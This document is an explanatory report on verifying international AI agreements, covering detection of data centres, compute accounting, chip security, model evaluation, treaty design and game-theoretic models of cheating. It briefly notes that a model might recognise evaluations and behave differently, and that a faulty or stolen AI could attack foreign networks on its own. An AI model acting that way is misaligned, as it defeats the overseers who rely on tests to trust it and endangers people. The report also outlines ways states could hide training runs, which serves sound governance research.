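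Satellites can photograph data centres without anyone's consent. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites reliably detect those above about 10 megawatts (MW), or roughly 10,000 H100 chips. Smaller ones are harder to tell apart from ordinary buildings, and there are many more buildings of that size to check. Electricity records could narrow the search if inspectors had access to them, and governments may share these records more readily than other intelligence.

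Finding a data centre doesn't reveal whether its computers are training a model, running a finished one or doing other work, such as simulating the climate. Ansari found no published study of how often someone relying on power measurements alone would mistake other computing for AI training. A government could make detection harder by hiding a site or spreading the work over many small ones.

### A training run in numbers

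A simple formula shows how large a site a training run needs:

chips = total operations ÷ (operations per chip per second × seconds)

Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10^26 FLOP. A developer whose chips each deliver 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second would need about 32,000 of them to finish a run at the limit in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. If each chip, with its share of the cooling and other equipment, uses 1.4 kilowatts (kW), the site needs about 45 megawatts (MW), so satellites should be able to find it.

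If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a developer can reach the same capability with a third of the compute it needed a year earlier.

| Years later | Compute for the same capability | Chips for 90 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | 45 MW |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 10,700 | 15 MW |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 3,600 | 5 MW |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 1,200 | 1.7 MW |

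After two years, a developer could build an equally capable model without breaking the rule, using 11 per cent of the permitted compute at a site that satellites might miss.

These inputs are illustrative. The example assumes that the run achieves a realistic 40 per cent of the H100's peak speed, which is about 10^15 FLOP a second in a number format common in training. Newer chips are faster, so a developer would need fewer of them. Koopmanschap and Barten's figures imply about 1 kW per chip instead of the example's 1.4 kW. That would reduce the power to 32 MW at the start and 3.6 MW after two years, still on opposite sides of the 10 MW line.

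The rate of algorithmic progress is the least certain input. Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models was halving about every eight months, or falling by a factor of 2.8 a year, with a range of five to 14 months. After two years, the site would need 11 MW if efficiency doubled each year, but less than 2 MW if it rose fivefold each year. The example is therefore a better guide to the direction of change than to when satellites could no longer detect such a run.

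A training run at the EU's existing threshold of 10^25 FLOP would need about 3,200 of the same chips and 4.5 MW over the same 90 days. Satellites might already miss a run of that size, so the AI Office can't rely on them to find models that companies fail to report.

The largest runs, by contrast, are becoming easier to see. Ansari reports that the compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. If that continued, a developer that now uses 10^26 FLOP would use 16 times as much in two years, which would take about 510,000 of the same chips and 720 MW. Outsiders could still find the sites of the most advanced training runs but lose track of the capability that the original limit was meant to control.

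Lowering the limit each year would keep it tied to the same capability, but inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips would fail before other parts of the system did. The 3.4 million chips with smaller or unknown owners could supply about 100 runs of 32,000 chips each, or more than 900 runs of 3,600 chips each, though no single owner has them all. A very low limit would also burden universities and businesses whose work is harmless.

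Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement to limit compute can hold back a given capability indefinitely. They think verification should focus on the newest and most powerful models, so that governments have time to understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. This aim is more modest than a permanent ban, but it suits what outsiders can observe.

### Checking what declared chips did

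Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can use compute accounting. The developer declares every large job its chips ran, and inspectors check that these jobs account for nearly all the work the chips could have done. A site with 100,000 chips, for instance, has 9 million chip-days available in 90 days. If inspectors can confirm how 95 per cent of them were used, the remaining 450,000 equal 5,000 chips running for the whole period. That is far too few for the 32,000-chip run in the example, but enough for the 3,600-chip run two years later.

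More efficient algorithms therefore weaken checks at declared sites too. Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic, because they expect inspectors to monitor each chip individually. If monitoring leaves doubts, they would cut the power to the site. That would certainly stop a violation, but also all the permitted work.

Inspectors can check a declared training run by repeating parts of it. The developer regularly saves the model's weights and records the data it used between saves. Inspectors pick some of these intervals at random, repeat the training on computers that both sides trust, and see whether they get nearly the same weights. If a run has 1,000 intervals and they repeat ten, the check uses 1 per cent of the original compute. The inspectors have an 89 per cent chance of picking at least one false interval if the developer faked 200 to cover up other work, but only about a 10 per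 cent chance if it faked ten. They may still miss a false interval they pick, since a developer might fabricate records that pass the test. Baker and colleagues list better tests for such records as an unsolved research problem.

Network traffic provides separate evidence. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange data, so inspectors could attach devices to the cables and compare a sample of the traffic with the declared work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record evidence of all data entering and leaving a group of AI computers. The method wouldn't cover undeclared computers. Encryption can also make recorded traffic useless unless the developer shares the key.

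Power and temperature sensors are simpler. They could show that a site uses more electricity than its declared jobs require, or that a job took suspiciously long. Accurate accounting might need a sensor for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. One sensor per rack of servers would be cheaper but less precise.

Software can also use power and network readings to recognise the type of job a computer is running. Ansari describes a test in which such software identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs. But the computers' operators cooperated, and nobody has systematically tested the method against an operator trying to disguise the job. Even a correct result would show only that the chips were training a model, not whether a rule banned that model.

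The most detailed evidence would come from the chips. Their built-in security features could produce a signed record of which code and data went into a model, and inspectors could use the signature to check that nobody had altered the record. However, the developer controls the chips and may be able to tamper with them. The chipmaker Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and its competitor AMD's versions of these security features, according to Baker and colleagues. Manufacturers often can't repair such flaws in chips they have already sold, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

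### Weights, test results and models in use

Inspectors cannot count copies of a model as they count missiles. If they can access a model's weights file, they can calculate a short code from it, called a hash. Identical files produce the same hash, so inspectors can confirm that the model a company uses is the one they tested. But even slight further training changes the hash, and the hash does not show whether copies exist elsewhere. Frontier models can take up terabytes, which may make theft easier to notice. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights inside a secure, closely monitored data centre. This cannot help with models whose weights a company has already published.

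To check a test result, inspectors need to know that the developer tested the right model and didn't interfere with the test. Confidential computing can protect the information each side wants to keep secret, including the developer's weights and the inspectors' questions. Each side encrypts its data, and a protected chip runs a program that both have examined and releases only the agreed result. Lawfare describes a demonstration of this approach by the nonprofit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic.

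A genuine test result can still be misleading. A model that completes a dangerous task has that ability, but one that fails might have succeeded with better instructions or more computing time. Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of evaluation is at an early stage, so secure hardware could authenticate the result of a poor test.

Anyone can test the public version of a model once it is in use, but Baker and colleagues point out that this doesn't reveal what a company or government does with the model internally. A dishonest operator might also recognise the tests and treat them differently. Running a few copies of a model takes much less compute than training a frontier model, so small-scale misuse could fall within the margin of error of compute accounting.

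AI is harder to check outside data centres. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, but that detailed rules on mobile devices such as weapons would probably face severe political obstacles. To check the software in a drone, for instance, inspectors would probably have to examine the drone itself, which few armed forces would allow.

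### What employees know

Employees may know about violations that no sensor can detect. Defectors, for example, exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors listed by OpenAI for GPT-4, 529 by Meta for Llama 3 and 1,254 by Google for Gemini. These lists probably leave out many others who could notice a violation, such as the people who build and maintain data centres.

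If 200 people know about a violation and each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 87 per cent. If only 20 people know, the chance falls to about 18 per cent. This assumes that they decide independently, which is doubtful if they all fear the same punishment. Regular private meetings with inspectors would make reporting safer. Employees would also need to see the relevant parts of the developer's declaration to be able to report false statements in it.

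Inspectors can interview staff and look for contradictions in what they say. Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology, so governments could start them quickly. Both may become less useful as AI does more of the research and fewer people help develop each model.

### How ready the methods are

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: chip security features, network devices, physical sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. Each layer could in principle verify compliance without the others, so a cheat would have to get past all six. The three technical layers still need substantial research, but governments could sooner deploy the three that depend on people. The layers are not fully independent, because the technical ones work only once somebody has found the chips. Old, unregistered chips could therefore escape several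 layers at once.

Ansari's taxonomy sorts 20 hardware methods by readiness. Some appear at more than one level, depending on how securely they must work.

| Readiness | What it means | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | Working prototypes or systems exist | Site inspections, power monitoring, cloud companies' billing records |
| Near term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Chip registries, location checks by software |
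| Needs research | Plausible, but no working prototype | Counting operations inside the chip, proof of how a developer trained a model |
| Speculative | An idea without a clear design | Training runs that start only after several governments approve them electronically |

Ansari cites an estimate that features built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into widespread use. If work had begun when Ansari's paper appeared in April 2026, the features would become widespread between late 2031 and 2034. Ansari expects chip manufacturing to spread to more countries between about 2032 and 2036, which would make it harder to require the features in every new chip. Both sets of dates are rough, and Ansari acknowledges that the readiness ratings are one author's judgement of the literature.

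Devices that inspectors attach to existing chips could be ready sooner. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years. But progress depends on funding. In August 2026 the American think tank IFP was still recommending that government and industry build hardware testbeds and a fully verifiable data centre. The research community is at least growing. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers met in May to discuss such methods.

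Ansari concludes that the methods a treaty most needs are the least mature. This is true of the most precise methods, but site inspections and power monitoring also suit a treaty and are available now. Scher and Thiergart argue that more access can often make up for missing technology. Governments that want an agreement soon would therefore have to accept more inspectors in their data centres than they might once the technology matures.

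### Quantity, purpose and behaviour

Inspectors could check a limit on compute by measuring chips and electricity use. Those measurements would not show whether a developer had broken a ban on training models for cyberattacks, because it could use the same chips, and much of the same code and data, to train a model that finds security flaws in order to fix them. Inspectors would have to study some of the developer's most closely guarded secrets and then judge its intent. Inspectors of biological laboratories face much the same problem, because defensive and offensive research can look alike.

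Negotiators can sometimes replace a rule about what something is used for with a rule about quantity. Scher and Thiergart suggest connecting chips in groups of, for example, 128, with very little capacity to exchange data with other groups. The chips could still run models that answer users' questions, but they could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors would only have to check the connections. However, this limit could lose its effect. Ansari cites research in which large-scale training needed only about a hundredth of the usual data exchange.

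Inspectors can check a rule about a model's behaviour only by testing a sample of requests. Suppose a model must refuse dangerous requests, and it refuses all 10,000 that inspectors try. The inspectors can then be 95 per cent confident that the model fails to refuse less than about 0.03 per cent of such requests. If users make 10 million of them a year, up to about 3,000 could still succeed. This estimate assumes that the tests resemble real requests, but an attacker will look for requests that the inspectors didn't try. Inspectors would also have to repeat the tests whenever the developer changed the model.

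Rules on quantity are easier to check but only loosely related to harm, because a model's size doesn't determine whether it is dangerous. They also need regular updating. Some researchers want to raise the EU's training-compute threshold to 10^26 FLOP because training runs have grown, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it. The European Commission can change the threshold, but the law has no formula for updating it.

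## Designing access, membership and response for an AI agreement

Once governments have a rule that inspectors can check, they still have to decide who joins, who inspects, what inspectors may see, what triggers a visit, who judges the findings and what happens after a breach. Five proposals differ widely on these questions.

The least demanding option is a warning arrangement between the United States and China, which War on the Rocks examines as a test case. Each country would declare in advance any training run above an agreed size, and undeclared runs above that size would be illegal. Neither country would have to limit its models' capabilities.

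*Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) describes a more ambitious idea, an agency that would set safety standards, monitor compliance and help distribute AI's benefits. Supporters of the idea include Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In some versions, the agency would track chips as the IAEA tracks uranium.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes a system modeled on aviation. An international body would certify whole countries according to how well they regulate AI companies. Certified countries would refuse AI products from uncertified countries and stop selling those countries advanced chips.

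In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The institute wants to halt the race to superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. It would also restrict research that makes AI more capable or harder to monitor.

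Finally, Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new inspectorate that watches data from many countries and sends people when something looks wrong.

| Proposal | Members | Who checks | What starts a visit | Response to a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning arrangement | United States and China | Joint secretariat | Evidence of a breach | Agreed in advance |
| IAEA-like agency | Most states | Agency inspectors | Routine or suspicion | Referral to governments |
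| Certification | States with civil AI | Auditors of national regulators | Audits | Trade restrictions |
| Draft treaty | United States and China, then all states | Inspectors beside the chips, national intelligence | Permanent presence or a challenge | Sanctions, up to disrupting a project |
| Layered inspectorate | Many states | New organisation | Unusual data, a request or routine | Left open |

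### Who joins

Two countries can negotiate faster than 190 and can give each other reciprocal access, as the United States and Russia did. But each built its own missiles on its own territory, whereas AI depends on a supply chain that runs through Taiwan and the Netherlands, and a developer can rent computers almost anywhere. An article in War on the Rocks accepts that a real arrangement would need cooperation from other states that host chips and cloud services.

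The draft treaty estimates that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, the next country would probably take a couple of years to catch up. A two-country pause would therefore gain time to recruit others, but not much more.

The draft agreement would offer other states security benefits and access to computers for permitted uses if they joined, and would use sanctions if necessary. Its governing council would begin with only the United States and China. This should make decisions quicker, but other members would have to accept inspections under rules that those two powers could change. Industrial states without nuclear weapons had a similar grievance about the NPT.

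Certification gives countries a commercial reason to join, much as the Montreal Protocol did. The comparison with aviation is weaker on enforcement. Airport authorities know which country certified an airliner before it lands, but a company can reach a foreign model over the internet and build it into a product without telling anyone. Thailand also had to satisfy foreign regulators because its airlines needed to land in their countries, whereas most countries would hurt themselves more than the United States by refusing American AI.

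### Who inspects

In a two-member agreement, each side could send its own experts, as under New START. But an American engineer who spent weeks in a Chinese data centre would learn things that American companies would like to know, and vice versa. An independent staff reduces this problem. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would copy the OPCW's relations with industry and the CTBTO's reliance on sensors, and they oppose giving the job to the IAEA.

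Recruiting the staff would be difficult. Inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while a senior engineer working on frontier models may earn $500,000 to $3 million. At the engineers' rates, 100 inspectors would cost $50 million to $300 million a year. Two governments that feared each other's AI could afford this, but an organisation with standard international salaries and members who pay late might not. The OPCW also loses expertise because it limits staff to seven years of service.

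Technicians can count chips and check seals, so not every inspector needs to be a leading researcher. Leading researchers are needed most for judging whether training records are genuine. Borrowing them from governments, as ICAO borrows auditors, would save money but revive the suspicion of spying.

The rules would also become outdated quickly. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the chemical treaty's 1997 procedures still largely work, whereas AI capabilities change over 6 to 24 months. ICAO needs about two years to adopt a standard, so an AI standard adopted the same way could be out of date by the time it took effect. The draft treaty therefore allows members to change its thresholds. ICAO's practice of adopting a change unless a majority objects could speed up these changes, although the United States and China would probably each want a veto.

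### Proving compliance without giving away secrets

The same chips may train a permitted model, serve customers, analyse intelligence and run military programmes. To confirm that a training run stayed below a limit, inspectors might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what the run involved. War on the Rocks points out that the answers would also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and how a leading laboratory organises its work.

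The article therefore proposes a requirement it calls "filterability". Technical and institutional barriers would have to separate the proof of compliance from the model's weights, the training methods and any military work, because inspectors' promises to ignore what they were not looking for would not be enough. The inspected country would also need to be able to check what the monitors had collected, kept and passed on. New START achieved something like this with its yes-or-no neutron test, but AI training has no single physical signal that settles compliance as clearly.

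Reporting only totals can still reveal sensitive information. Suppose a laboratory reports each week what share of its computing power went into training. The figure is 20 per cent for two months, 80 per cent for the next three, and then 20 per cent again. A rival then knows when the laboratory started and finished training a large model, and can guess when it will release the next one. Outages would show how reliable the country's computers are. The rival can infer more by combining these records with electricity data, satellite images and job advertisements, and it can keep the records until it has better AI to analyse them.

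It would be safer to report only once a quarter whether any undeclared run had exceeded the limit. Four yes-or-no answers a year contain at most four bits of information, while a weekly figure with 100 possible values contains up to 345 bits a year (52 × log₂ 100). However, the report might appear three months after a violation began, and inspectors who received a "yes" would have no idea where to look.

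Confidential computing could produce these short answers from the laboratory's records, but both sides would have to trust the chip. China might suspect a hidden weakness in American hardware, and the United States might suspect that China had tampered with the chips it held. Managed access, such as putting a cover over a server, would help protect the equipment, but a laboratory's most valuable secrets are in its files, and a cover would not protect those once inspectors asked for the logs.

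Military computers are the hardest case. If an AI agreement exempted military data centres, as the NPT exempts the military plants of its five nuclear-weapon states, a government could move a forbidden training run into one. Counting chips and measuring power use at those sites could be a compromise, but even this would expose part of a country's military capacity. War on the Rocks treats the idea that monitoring of frontier computing could be filtered against a hostile state as conjecture.

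### What triggers a visit

Andersson Sundén and colleagues want most of the information to come from electricity data, chip export records, patterns of cloud use and voluntary reports from computers. Inspectors would visit the most important sites routinely and other sites when the data looked unusual or a member asked. An unusual reading could also trigger a challenge inspection automatically, so no government would have to accuse another.

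This is a sensible response to the record of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The paper says that governments avoid challenge inspections when the suspect has a powerful protector, but no member has ever requested one against any country. The CTBT is only a partial precedent, because it has the sensors but requires 30 votes for an inspection. IAEA staff can already request access without a complaint from a member, but the suspect can still refuse, as North Korea did in 1993.

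False alarms could also overwhelm the inspectors. If the network compared one reading a day from each of 1,000 data centres with the centre's declaration, and wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of honest readings, it would raise about 365 false alarms a year. By comparison, the OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 2025. It would be more practical for the network to request an explanation automatically, and for inspectors to visit only if the explanation did not account for the reading.

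The draft treaty relies less on triggers because inspectors would initially have continuous access to the chips. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, together outside monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip delivers 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second, a group of 16 would need about five years to reach the banned level of 10^24 FLOP, but only 18 days to reach 10^22, the level that requires approval. Twenty such groups could reach the banned level together in about 90 days if they could train efficiently over long distances. Each site would have a legal number of chips, so inspectors would have to discover that the sites were working together.

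### Who judges, and what they can do

The IAEA leaves penalties to the UN Security Council and individual governments, and Wasil concludes from the cases of Iran, Syria and Russia that enforcement depends on powerful states. That dependence is a bigger problem for AI, because the two most important parties would be the United States and China, and both have vetoes in the Security Council. A council of only those two countries could not find either in violation without that country's own vote, unless the treaty barred the accused from voting.

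A joint secretariat could more realistically establish the facts and leave the judgement to each government, as the CTBTO does. War on the Rocks adds that the parties should agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and what its consequences will be. They could still disagree about whether a breach had happened, but they would have less room to argue that it was trivial.

The draft treaty's responses include sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, disrupting a project to build superintelligence. The threat of disruption is credible against a small state or a company, but disrupting a nuclear power's project could cause the kind of war that the treaty's supporters hope to avoid. Losing a certificate is a milder penalty, and it works only if enough buyers are willing to go without the product.

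The simplest response to a violation is to stop complying too. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that this can make an agreement more stable. If both countries keep usable chips under observation, one can abandon the agreement quickly, but the other can resume the restricted work just as quickly once it notices, so the cheat gains only a short lead. This assumes that nobody has compromised the monitoring, since a hidden violation could last much longer.

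### Accidents and hotlines

A faulty or stolen AI system might attack a foreign network without any government ordering it. In September 2026, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed ways to stop such an attack from starting a war, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Sisson wants the United States and China to let only humans start AI-enabled cyberattacks on each other's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would ban AI from deciding to use nuclear weapons and from attacking nuclear command systems on its own. He also wants protection for energy, finance and healthcare systems, a common definition of "meaningful human control", and a military hotline for AI incidents.

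These red lines would be very hard to verify, because a country under attack could not tell from the attack alone whether a person had approved it. They could still help governments decide what to ask each other. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973, as War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* recounts. President Obama used the link in 2016 to warn Russia about election interference.

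Emergency calls between governments only help if someone answers. Chinese officials refused American calls about a suspected spy balloon in February 2023. Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, says that they wait for the leadership to agree on a response, which may take days. An AI agent could do a lot of damage in that time. Wasil notes that the IAEA has a centre that shares information during nuclear emergencies and helps countries ask for assistance. A similar centre for AI might still receive reports when two governments aren't speaking to each other.

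Neither government has endorsed the experts' proposals. After preparatory talks in September, Treasury Secretary Bessent said the next step was to define protocols for uncontrollable AI agents and for non-state groups that seek cyber or biological weapons (Qazinform, *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*). Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* warns against treating the dialogue as an arms control negotiation and says that even agreed red lines on cyber operations are too much to hope for in the dialogue's next phase. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) argues for practical cooperation alongside competition.

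### Why detection deters less as advanced AI gets closer

In RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (2026), Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon model two rivals that each want to be the first to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across all kinds of mental work.

1. At the outset, each state decides how closely to supervise its AI companies, over and above its domestic needs. Licences, chip registries, audits and incident reports give it evidence that it can later show its rival.
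2. In every period until AGI arrives, each state decides whether to comply, race openly or cheat in secret. If the other side detects cheating, it can punish it in later periods.

The first stage matters because a government that doesn't know what its companies are doing can't prove that they are complying. The OPCW has this problem with the 62 members that lack some or all of the necessary laws. Oversight is also costly, and a state has little reason to pay for it if it doubts that its rival will do the same. Both states may then stay opaque even though they would prefer restraint.

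In the second stage, the threat of punishment loses force as AGI approaches. A simplified version, with invented numbers, shows why. Suppose restraint is worth 2 units a year to each state, and the punishment for cheating is that restraint ends. Cheating would gain a state 6 units. It is deterred if

chance of detection × 2 × years left before AGI ≥ 6

A state has less to gain if it also fears that its own rushed project could cause a catastrophe. If that fear lowers the gain by 3 units, the gain falls from 6 to 3.

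| Years left after detection | Detection rate needed | Rate needed if the cheat also fears catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 15% |
| 6 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 75% | 38% |
| 3 | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | Impossible | 75% |
| 1 | Impossible | Impossible |

With two years left, even perfect inspectors could not deter a state that cared only about winning, because it would lose at most 4 units of cooperation by cheating and gain 6. RAND therefore recommends linking what a state receives after AGI to how it behaved before, and setting this up early, while ordinary punishment can still support it. For example, states that complied could receive a share of the benefits. However, a state that won the race by cheating might also refuse to share.

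The result depends on what governments believe, since nobody knows when AGI will arrive. A company's announcement that it is two years from AGI could weaken an agreement even if the company is wrong. The model also treats AGI's arrival as the end of the game. If the advantage grew gradually, the other state could still retaliate afterwards, and detection would keep more of its value. Different assumptions about the rivals' aims can lead to worse outcomes. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a game that the United States and China play only once. Cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but the two states end up sabotaging each other.

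*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) finds that the time to respond to cheating can shrink even if neither country's AI improves. During a pause, both countries keep adding computers, so a secret restart makes faster progress the later it begins. In Gan's example, the country in second place starts six months behind. It would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped, partly because it has less to copy as the gap closes. After two years of pause, it would need only 5.7 months. As this time shrinks, inspectors have to detect cheating sooner, which costs more. Once the time falls below 6.9 months, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth.

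| Assumption | How long cooperation can last |
|---|---|
| Basic example | 18.9 months |
| Both countries do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Not at all |

Plan A, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, has the two countries pause for five years from 2035. Even with cheap monitoring, Gan's example covers only about half that time. The figures are illustrative, and Gan leaves out the damage from exposed secrets, which would make monitoring even less attractive. The period is limited because computing power doubles every six months, and an agreement that also restricted new chips would slow that growth. Limiting chip production may therefore be as important to a long pause as inspecting training.

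### The case against a nuclear-style agreement

Critics of the nuclear comparison point out that Hiroshima had shown everyone the danger before governments created the IAEA. Wasil notes that experts still disagree about whether and how AI could cause a catastrophe. War on the Rocks adds that some arms treaties depended on rivals accepting that they were roughly equal and could destroy each other. A country that expects a lasting monopoly from winning the AI race has no similar reason to hold back. This objection also applies to the warning arrangement, because the leader would be giving away part of its advantage.

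Andersson Sundén and colleagues object instead that a chemical inspector looks for a forbidden substance, while an AI inspector has to decide whether a capability is dangerous. They overstate the contrast, since many listed chemicals have civil uses and the Chemical Weapons Convention defines a weapon by its purpose. But chemical inspectors can measure quantities and traces, and tests of AI models give much less certain results.

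The nuclear system is also a troubled model. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that the NPT's 2026 review conference ended without agreement on a final document, and expresses doubt that treaties of the superpower era can work among three nuclear "peers". It is more optimistic about cooperation on issues that involve both AI and nuclear weapons. An agreement on those issues would be much narrower than an AI version of the NPT.

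Others object to global regulation itself. Trump has warned that broad restraints could help China, while Beijing sees many American technology controls as a way of preserving American dominance. By its own text, the draft treaty would give up useful AI, end the American lead, burden industry and create some openings for authoritarian rule. Its stated justification is that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is intolerable. A government that thought the chance was far smaller, or that a rival would cheat successfully, could reasonably refuse to join.

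The fear of espionage is the hardest to dismiss because the CIA had infiltrated inspections in Iraq. War on the Rocks argues that better technology can make it worse. AI that helps inspectors spot a hidden training run also helps them infer secrets from the same data. If the inspected country then releases less data, more uncertainty remains, and opponents of the agreement in the other country can use that uncertainty to demand more access. This is a strong argument against giving a rival detailed training records, but a much weaker one against counting chips at declared sites, which reveals less and would still make a very large secret run harder to hide.
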